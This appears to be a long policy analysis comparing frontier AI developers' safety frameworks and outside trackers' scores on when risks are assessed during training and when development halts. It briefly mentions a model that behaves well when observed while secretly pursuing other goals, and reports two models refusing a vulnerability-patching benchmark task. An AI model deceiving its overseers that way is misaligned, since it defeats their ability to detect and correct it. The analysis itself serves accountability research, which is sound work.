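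OpenAI's 2026 documents differ on when to assess risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, says that risk assessment "may take place" during development, but the firm requirement is a set of evaluations before deployment. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

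OpenAI went further on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It also monitors reinforcement learning (the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards) whenever its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot rule out a top-priority alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

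Unlike scheduled assessments, this kind of monitoring leaves no gaps. But it detects what a model does, whereas a capability evaluation measures what the model could do if asked, so neither can replace the other. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment.

### One training run under each rule

Suppose a developer fully assesses its latest model and, two months later, begins a five-month pre-training run. The run ends seven months after the assessment, with ten times the old model's effective compute. If compute accumulates at a steady pace, the new model matches the old model's effective compute after about two weeks of training. It reaches twice that amount after one month, four times after two months and six times after three. Post-training and release follow the pre-training run.

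| Company and rule | When a test of the new model first falls due | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | End of month one, three months after the last assessment | Whether an unfinished model counts as an "AI system" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | End of month two, at four times the effective compute | Whether a checkpoint counts as a "new model" |
| Microsoft | Some time during the five months, then at the end | How many tests to run during pre-training, and when |
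| Amazon | Some time during the five months | How many tests to run, and when |
| Meta | At the "first checkpoint" | Which checkpoint that is |
| G42 | Some time during the five months | The dates, and whether a benchmark comparison will be enough |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | At a checkpoint of OpenAI's choice, if forecasts justify it; otherwise before deployment | How worrying the forecast must be, and which checkpoint to choose |
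| Google DeepMind | At "various moments" in development, perhaps including the end of month five; a risk assessment is due for external release | Which parts of the assessment to do before then |
| Magic | End of month five, on a coding benchmark | When the tests for dangerous capabilities will follow |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | On public release, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks | Whether limited use of a checkpoint by staff counts as deployment |

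Now that Anthropic's old trigger is gone, only Naver's rule sets a test date during the run. If Naver tests the unfinished model at the end of month one, the next quarterly test falls at the end of month four. A sixfold increase from the first test would require twelve times the old model's compute, which the run never reaches. But if the first quarterly test covers only finished systems, the new model reaches the sixfold trigger at the end of month three.

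Anthropic's old rule would have required only one comprehensive assessment of the new model during the run, at the end of month two. The next would have been due at sixteen times the old model's compute, or six months later, so effective compute could grow by another factor of 2.5 before the run ended without requiring another comprehensive test. OpenAI's 2023 rule, counting from the last assessed model, would have required tests at the end of months one, two and four.

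Calendar-based rules also depend on when the previous assessment happened. If the developer had assessed its old model on the day the run began, a six-month deadline would have fallen a month after the run ended. An assessment can also fall due during the run but not cover the model being trained. If the last assessment was one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the next would be due by the end of month four, but Anthropic would not have to discuss a new model that it had not yet deployed.

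Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and G42 each promised some testing during training, which is more than Anthropic's current policy requires. In the example, they could all comply with tests at very different points. A test at the end of month one would examine a model trained with a fifth of the final compute.

### Whether anyone requires a written assessment before training

None of the nine timing rules requires a company to write a risk assessment of a planned model before training starts. Most call for tests, so they could not apply at that stage.

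In one respect, Anthropic's current policy comes fairly close to requiring a risk assessment before training. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". Anthropic also explains in its Risk Reports how it decided whether to continue developing AI in light of the risks. But the policy does not specify that starting a training run always counts as a relevant decision, or that the officer must first have a written assessment of the model the company intends to train, so an existing report on older models might be enough.

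Magic's rule could delay a training run. Once the company has passed the 50% mark, it must have a way of testing for danger and a plan for mitigations before substantial further development, which would presumably include the next large run. But it does not have to judge the risk of the next model in advance.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to a written assessment. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

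*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several internal checks that the procedure would include. The training team would complete the document before starting or continuing a run. Someone from another team would then write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If a priority alarm went unanswered for too long, the run would pause automatically. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a new security vulnerability or other problem undermined the case.

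This resembles the justification for large training runs that British officials suggested in October 2023, but OpenAI's own leaders and overseers would read it instead of governments. It would be a stronger procedure than any of the nine timing rules. OpenAI was putting it into practice internally in September, but published it as early guidelines and was still writing the framework that would codify them.

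The guidelines also concern reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. By then the company has a base model with weights that someone could steal. In the terms of paragraph I, a safety case at that point is an assessment during training, and it would come too late to inform the decision to begin pre-training.

### Conditions for halting development

METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. That count was made before Anthropic changed its policy. Amazon and Naver have rules on when to test but promised only to withhold deployment. NVIDIA has no such rule, though it promised to be able to pause development "when necessary".

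The conditions for pausing vary a good deal. Microsoft's is the broadest, because it will pause both development and deployment if it identifies any risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. G42 will pause further development if it cannot achieve the level of security a model needs, but if it lacks safeguards against misuse, it will only restrict deployment. Magic will stop if a model passes its benchmark threshold before the dangerous-capability tests are ready.

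Meta will pause while it investigates a model that appears to enable a catastrophic attack that would not otherwise be possible. It will resume if it can reduce the risk to a moderate level, or if it finds that other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe and a reassessment places the model at a lower risk level. OpenAI will halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model rated Critical, for its cybersecurity skills.

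Google DeepMind's condition for halting development is the loosest of those METR quotes at length. The company gives examples of when a model that has reached a threshold can be developed further, including when the company "otherwise" judges its security to be adequate. METR counts this as a condition for halting because a model that fails the standard should not be developed further. But Google DeepMind sets the standard and decides whether the model has met it.

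In nearly every case, the company must first find that a model has reached a threshold or poses a risk that the available safeguards can't handle. Without a test during training, the company will make that finding too late to stop the run. Besides the danger of stolen weights, METR pointed out that developers may be able to detect and correct some problems only during training, such as a model that behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing other goals.

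Suppose the new model in the five-month run crosses a halting threshold at the end of month three. Magic would first check its benchmark two months later, when the run ended. Microsoft might find the problem quickly, but if it had done its only check during pre-training in month one, it would also find out at the end. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have completed its one required comprehensive assessment a month before the crossing, although it had promised closer monitoring if it lacked the necessary security. Naver would have a test due at the end of month four and could catch the problem with a month of training left, but it never promised to halt development.

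Only one company sets a date for testing during a training run, and it states no condition for stopping the run. The companies that do state such a condition don't set a date for testing during the run. Some may test much more often than their rules require, but an outsider who wanted to hold them to a promise to halt training would have to argue that the promise implies a duty to test.

Frameworks show only what companies promised to do. Anthropic may still test its checkpoints at every fourfold increase in compute, even though its policy no longer requires it to. Amazon's promise to evaluate models during training does not establish that it has ever done so.

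## Signatories with no framework or no timing rule

The frameworks of xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere have no timing rule. Eight other signatories had still not published a framework for severe risks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

### How the count reaches eight

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, lists six signatories with no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Its list of companies that have published frameworks also omits IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised how it already governs AI, but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other device rather than a remote server.

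These two bring the total from six to eight. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, citing METR, also concludes that eight of the twenty signatories "failed to honor their commitment". That number is right if the standard is what the companies promised, a document about severe risks. The conclusion is still a little harsh on IBM and Samsung, since both published something.

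METR had already counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, so it seems that no other signatory published one in the following nine months. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve.

Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and none of the three Chinese signatories had. Three of the other six had published one. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had one signatory with a framework (Naver and G42, respectively) and one without (Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute).

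Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026. Any of the other six may have published one since METR's count.

### Mistral

The June 2026 finding comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which lists Mistral as having signed the Commitments without publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses the index to compare the safety practices of nine leading AI companies.

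Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a framework with measurable tiers of risk, but the chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Mistral's signature therefore does not prove that it has to write a framework.

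Mistral could also have written a framework without publishing it, or published one after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The gap became more important in October 2026, when Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, its most capable model to date. Mistral said the model ranked among the top five on an independent index of how well AI finds and fixes security flaws in real software. It also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security competitions.

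Mistral planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity specialists, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model, using it with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. On 29 October, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release.

Testers assessed the model before Mistral released its weights, a step Mistral could not undo. Some of this testing may count as assessment during training, because Mistral was still refining the model. But the public could already use the preview during the testing. Mistral had published no thresholds, so outsiders could not tell what result would have led it to withhold the weights.

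### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

Trackers disagreed for a time about whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had a safety framework. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, while METR listed the company as having none. In its July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute changed the entry to "not published" and advised Zhipu to publish a full framework. The earlier entry was probably a mistake.

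In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made similar promises when they signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they pledged to assess safety before making models public and to test continuously "throughout the model's lifecycle", including by red-teaming. A July 2025 update added a promise to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

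The Future of Life Institute names Zhipu as a signatory of the Chinese commitments, which the institute reproduced for reference only. Its index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI. The pledge to test throughout the lifecycle could include training, as could the similar wording in paragraph I. However, outsiders cannot learn from a shared pledge which thresholds Zhipu uses or when it tests, so the pledge does not replace a framework.

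The closest Chinese equivalent to a framework comes from an organisation that never signed the Seoul Commitments. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development as well as on release.

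The Shanghai framework also covers the stage before training, which the nine timing rules mostly leave out. It recommends that developers use scaling laws to predict a model's capabilities before developing it, then assess the model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The forecasts would have the weaknesses that Lourie and colleagues found, but a company that followed the advice would at least have considered the risks before starting a training run. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a similar framework of its own.

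Chinese developers also publish few results from their risk evaluations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen developers had published any. It also describes how a government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. The test does not show whether or when Zhipu evaluates its own models for dangerous capabilities.

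### The frameworks of xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere

The three frameworks without a timing rule share little else. METR checked each one for nine common elements, and the table shows the elements that matter most for assessment during training.

| Element | xAI | NVIDIA | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Rule on when or how often to evaluate | No | No | No |
| Promise to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | No | No | No |
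| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No | No |

xAI relies on numbers more than most companies do. It aims to prevent misuse that poses a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. For biological and chemical weapons, it has also identified five steps in the process for which its models should not give detailed information or substantial help.

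Numerical criteria are easier to check than a phrase such as "notably more capable". But xAI's apply to deployment decisions, so it could satisfy them by testing the finished model once. xAI also says only that it "may utilize" these thresholds, metrics and procedures, so it might not use them at all.

Outside reviewers disagree about how binding xAI's thresholds are. METR counts xAI among the nine companies that set conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Both assessed the same document, dated 20 August 2025, which was still the latest version the institute found in June 2026.

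The institute also lowered its assessment of how far xAI had put the framework into practice. In November 2025 it described the framework as "substantially implemented", based on xAI's answers to a survey. In July 2026 it described implementation as "in progress", but this time xAI had not returned the survey. The lower assessment may reflect a lack of information from xAI rather than a change in what the company does.

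NVIDIA says it can pause development when necessary, but it has no capability thresholds to define when that is and no date by which it must check. Its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. This may suit a chip designer that makes models for many purposes, but it means NVIDIA decides case by case whether a training run has become dangerous. An outsider would find it very hard to show that NVIDIA should have paused and did not.

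Cohere's framework is the furthest from what paragraph I describes. It provides for a final review before release, after training is over. It also mostly covers risks other than the catastrophic ones that concern other companies. METR lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are serious harms, but testing for them during training would not show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

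Two of the three companies have accepted a timing rule through the European code. Cohere signed the whole code, and xAI signed its safety chapter, which calls for light evaluations at "trigger points". A company can define these by training compute or stage of development, among other things. As with Mistral, the rule applies only if the company has a model that poses systemic risk. NVIDIA is not on the European Commission's list of signatories. METR's findings on NVIDIA and Cohere date from December 2025, and either company may have revised its framework since.

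### Possible reasons for the gaps

None of the eight companies without a framework seems to have publicly explained why it doesn't have one.

Some of the eight may believe that they have no frontier model, which is easy to argue because the Commitments define the term loosely. The argument is most plausible for Samsung, if its AI work consists mainly of models small enough to run on a phone. Mistral also has a case, because it trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, far fewer than the largest developers use.

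Professional annotators gave Mistral's Large 4 an average score of 3.74 out of 5 for coding quality in a blind comparison that Mistral ran with the company Surge AI. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 3.60, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 4.22. On this evidence, Mistral and Zhipu were behind the leaders in October 2026, but not by much.

But Mistral announced Large 4's results under the heading "Frontier performance" and said that the model surpassed leading closed models at some tasks, such as locating things in images. It also reported that Large 4 had the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability. Large 4 ranked first partly because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused to do the task and scored near zero. Even so, if a model ranks among the world's top five for cybersecurity, its developer can hardly assume that the Commitments don't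 apply to it.

A company behind the leaders can still publish a framework, as Magic did. METR has drafted an example for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A company that expects to stay behind could say so in a few pages and state what would change that expectation.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation. MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the Paris summit, but so did Magic and NVIDIA, which both appear to have published frameworks by March. The other six companies signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months to prepare.

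The Chinese companies may consider their government's rules sufficient. Those rules require a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public, although the assessment mainly covers content rather than catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute criticised Zhipu for "passive deference to regulation" and urged it to do more safety research of its own.

However, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute found no signatures from leaders of the other eight companies in its index. Signing a letter is much easier than writing a framework and keeping to it, but it suggests that Zhipu's lack of a framework is not simply due to indifference to extreme risks.

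Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused leading AI companies of using the safety debate to cover up their own "negligence", according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk. These views might explain why Mistral did not prioritize a framework, but Mensch's remark was an attack on his rivals and does not explain why Mistral signed the Commitments and then published no framework.

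The lack of enforcement is probably part of the reason each of the eight companies has not published a framework. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commitments put no more legal pressure on the twelve companies that did publish. It helps explain why the count stayed at twelve after the Paris summit, since the other eight faced no penalty and no new deadline.

Companies have a more practical reason to sign the European code, because the European Commission says that signing reduces their administrative burden and gives them more legal certainty under the AI Act. Mistral and IBM signed the code, although neither had published the framework it promised at Seoul.

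## How outside groups scored the companies

No official body checks whether the signatories keep the Commitments, so outside groups have graded the companies. Some groups compare a company with the text agreed at Seoul, some score its published framework against an ideal, and others try to judge what the company does in practice. A company can do well by one method and badly by another, and readers may learn very little from its overall grade about whether it assesses risks before or during training.

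### Early checks against the text

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that scores AI companies on safety, went through the Commitments paragraph by paragraph and listed which companies were already complying. He worked quickly from public information, gave no grades and invited corrections.

On paragraph I, he judged that Google and Anthropic were assessing dangerous capabilities well. He thought OpenAI probably was too, although it had not published the details. He considered Meta's work on cyberattacks and weapons insufficient, and credited no other company with any work. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to regular assessments, and Google said that it "aims" to do them, but he found nothing similar from any other company.

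Stein-Perlman followed the Commitments' numbering, so his list is easy to compare with the text. But he did not distinguish tests during training from repeated tests of a finished model, so even his entry on regular assessment only partly covers the clause on training.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing frameworks. It had examined whether the sixteen original signatories had adopted "red line" policies for evaluating risk, and gave companies letter grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise.

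Six of the original signatories had no published framework for severe risks, so they probably received the F grades. That would leave four companies, including Meta and xAI, that had published something but omitted part of what they promised. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague at every company, even OpenAI and Microsoft.

The tracker's maker advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. The grades were one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. A single letter also doesn't show which component is missing. A company that ignored training could receive the same grade as one that tested throughout training but set poor thresholds.

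Summaries of the Commitments also tend to leave out the training clause. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, refers to the tracker and says the signatories pledged to do red-team testing, protect model weights and publish frameworks for severe risks. It does not mention assessing risks before or during training.

### Marking the frameworks against an ideal

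*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scores. The researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, examined what the twelve published frameworks commit each company to do. They scored these commitments against an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power.

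The researchers used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score. Every company received a score on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. Each score came with an explanation and any supporting quotations. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it covers the matter moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers drafted the scores and two others checked them for consistency.

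Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying promises their competitors have already made.

The scores are low partly because the researchers compared the companies with an ideal that they called aspirational, since AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. G42's third-place score of 24% also needs some caution because SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

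The scores are based on companies' documents, so they will be too low for a company that tests carefully but writes little, and too high for one that makes ambitious promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present but didn't judge its quality, so a company could earn credit for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

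They acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%. Small differences in the overall scores, such as Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, therefore mean very little. The gap between the leaders and Naver or Cohere is too large to dismiss as a difference in judgement.

### How often companies promise to test

Criterion 3.2.1.2, on the frequency of evaluations, is the most relevant to the training clause. A framework fully meets it if it sets out a process for regularly repeating evaluations, with the greatest possible effort to bring out what the model can do. The schedule must depend both on time, such as every six months, and on growth in the effective compute used for training. The company must also justify its choice of intervals.

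Anthropic scored 100%, the only perfect score among the 780. Naver scored 90%, Microsoft 75%, and G42 and Magic 50% each. The other seven companies scored 10% or less, and six of those scored zero.

This seems to conflict with METR's finding that nine of the same twelve frameworks have rules on when or how often to test. The table compares these findings and those on halting. The percentages come from Stelling and colleagues.

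| Company | Timing rule, according to METR | Score for frequency of evaluations | Condition for halting development, according to METR | Score for policy on halting | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 100% | Yes | 50% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 0% | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | 50% | Yes | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | 0% | Yes | 50% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 10% | Yes | 10% | 20% |
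| Microsoft | Yes | 75% | Yes | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | 0% | No | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | No | 0% | No | 50% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | 0% | Yes | 25% | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | 50% | Yes | 25% | 11% |
| Naver | Yes | 90% | No | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 0% | No | 0% | 8% |

The findings on timing are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained any rule about when to test, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule. The three companies without a rule all scored zero for frequency. The results differ for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which all say something about when they will test but don't commit to an interval.

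Careless reading is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two groups agreed exactly on a related question. METR found that seven companies promised to try to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether testers would try as hard as a real attacker, and only the same seven scored above zero.

A company can score high on frequency without promising to test during training. The criterion is mainly meant to catch improvements that an earlier test missed, such as better fine-tuning or better prompting. A company could earn much of the credit by retesting a finished model every six months.

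Amazon explicitly promised evaluations during training but scored zero because the word "ongoing" doesn't specify a schedule. Magic scored 50%. According to the study, Magic commits to quarterly evaluations, although its main benchmark check comes at the end of a training run. Magic's promise is easier for an outsider to check, though Amazon's is closer to the wording of paragraph I.

The overall scores are an even worse guide to timing. Frequency makes up 25% of the marks for monitoring capabilities, which make up 40% of the marks for continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. The weight of the frequency criterion is therefore:

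0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

Anthropic's score of 100% for frequency contributed 1.25 percentage points of its 34% total. OpenAI scored zero for frequency, and a score of 100% would have raised its total only from 33% to about 34%.

The best score, Anthropic's, is also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, before the company dropped its compute-based trigger. The newer policy would probably earn some credit for the regularity of its Risk Reports, but Naver would now have the highest score for frequency.

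Google DeepMind had already replaced the fixed evaluation schedule in the first version of its framework with a promise of "regular" evaluations. OpenAI dropped its rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman singled out these two companies and a third for promising regular assessment, or at least aiming for it. All three have since dropped their fixed schedules for testing new models.

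### Frequent tests and weak assessments

Naver scored 90% for frequency but only 7% for risk analysis and evaluation. The risk analysis and evaluation criteria cover how much risk a company will accept, which results would indicate too much, and how well its safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues found that Naver's framework lacked risk indicators and did not mention modelling how a risk could lead to harm. The framework described few safeguards and did not link them to particular risks.

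Naver also scored zero on whether it had shown that its tests would bring out a model's full abilities. It could test every three months as scheduled and still miss a dangerous skill, or find one without having decided in advance how to respond. Frequent tests of this kind fall short of the risk assessment described in paragraph I.

OpenAI has the opposite problem. It scored highest for risk analysis and evaluation (28%) and for explaining how testers would bring out a model's abilities (90%), but it scored zero for frequency. The study lists as one weakness that it is unclear how often OpenAI runs evaluations during development and after deployment. OpenAI's tests are more likely to find a dangerous skill if it runs them in time, but its framework gives outsiders little assurance that it will.

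Before Anthropic changed its policy, it did best on the combination of frequency (100%) and bringing out abilities (75%). But it scored 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, partly because it defined the risk it would accept only indirectly, through levels of capability.

Naver is one of several companies behind the leaders that scored well on a particular point. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI received the highest score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies. They also offer a less flattering explanation: companies with less capable models can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company can fairly easily set a goal of testing every quarter if it expects all the results to be reassuring.

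### Halting development and leaving room for discretion

Testing during training helps only if the company acts on a bad result. Criterion 2.2.4 requires a company to promise to pause development, deployment or both if it cannot show that its safeguards meet the level it has set for a dangerous model. The company must also explain how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

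No company scored above 50%. Meta came closest to satisfying the reviewers, who praised it as the only company with both a clear commitment to put development on hold and a clear process for deciding when to do so. However, Meta's commitment applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta might have no reason to stop if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI committed to halting development at its "Critical" level but did not discuss withdrawing a model from use.

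xAI also scored 50%, although METR found no condition for halting development in its framework. Part of the explanation is that METR counted development and deployment separately, and Stelling and colleagues gave credit for either. But xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Microsoft's firmer promise to pause scored only 25%, and the reviewers called its trigger vague.

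It is hard to see why xAI's promise deserves twice Microsoft's score, especially since the scoring rules penalise discretionary language. The study acknowledges that another reviewer could reasonably disagree in some cases, and this is probably one of them.

Some of these scores may also be too generous now. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Reviewers said the shift had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios made it the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

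Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Senior executives usually make the final decisions. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Outsiders cannot use such a framework to predict what a company will do, or to show afterwards that it broke its commitments.

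The training clause would score badly by the same standard because it also has a qualifier, "as appropriate". A company that copies the phrase into its framework repeats the promise accurately but does not make it more definite.

There is a case for giving companies some discretion, because nobody yet knows which practices will work best and a rigid rule could push a company into tests that produce little useful information. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they consider it a bigger problem in one meant to let regulators and the public hold the company to account. Accountability is one of the Commitments' three outcomes, so the loose language is difficult to defend by the standards the companies agreed to.

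Some companies have loosened their wording further. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its safety arguments "will be updated" as it learned more, and in version 3.0 that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The signatories agreed at Seoul to publish their reasons when their approaches changed, so if the finding is right, xAI and Google DeepMind fell short of that part of the Commitments. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its reasons much more easily than they can check anything that happens during a training run.

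### Grades for what companies do

The Future of Life Institute relies less on frameworks. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The overall grade is an average across the six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Zhipu a D-. xAI and Mistral failed. The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed the Commitments.

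Risk assessment, one of the six areas, covers what companies have done to assess their current flagship models rather than what they have promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and the institute ranked OpenAI first for its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Meta received a D+, xAI a D-, and Zhipu and Mistral an F.

The six indicators in this area include tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, and meaningful access for independent experts before public release. None of them covers assessment before or during training. A company could improve its grade by giving outsiders more time with a finished model, which would be worthwhile but would not address the training clause.

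The institute does recommend earlier assessment in one case, advising OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. That assessment would come before public release, though it could still come after training.

The index also has an indicator for the Seoul Commitments, one of ten in the area on information sharing. The institute says the indicator measures adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks. Experts choose how much weight to give each indicator and assign one grade for the whole area, so there is no separate grade for keeping the Commitments.

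AI Lab Watch (2025), which Stein-Perlman runs, gives companies percentage scores in seven categories. In July 2025, risk assessment counted for 27% of the total, more than any other category. Anthropic scored 44% in that category, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 29%. Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 1% each. No category deals specifically with assessment during training, although some of the evidence on risk assessment may concern it.

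AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft 1%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for the frequency of its evaluations. Both scores could be fair. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, and Microsoft has promised to test regularly, including during pre-training. AI Lab Watch also considers what companies have done and published, which in Microsoft's case was little.

The trackers disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind for a similar reason. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to its more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's more discretionary wording. Other trackers also give credit for work such as safety research and reports on particular models. Evidence of what companies do would be more useful than the wording of their commitments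 for understanding what happens in a training run, but neither AI Lab Watch nor the Future of Life Institute can see most of what happens before release. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

All the trackers rank Anthropic first, but they share material, so their agreement is less convincing than if each had gathered its own evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts decided the grades. It also drew on AI Lab Watch for its review of safety research.

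The groups also covered different numbers of companies. The Midas Project graded the original signatories, and Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve that had published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute covers seven signatories and AI Lab Watch covers six. Companies such as IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute have therefore had little detailed scrutiny, even though they made the same promises as the other signatories.

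None of these trackers separately scores the training clause in paragraph I. Stein-Perlman's list is closest in structure because it has an entry for the paragraph, while the frequency criterion is closest in substance.

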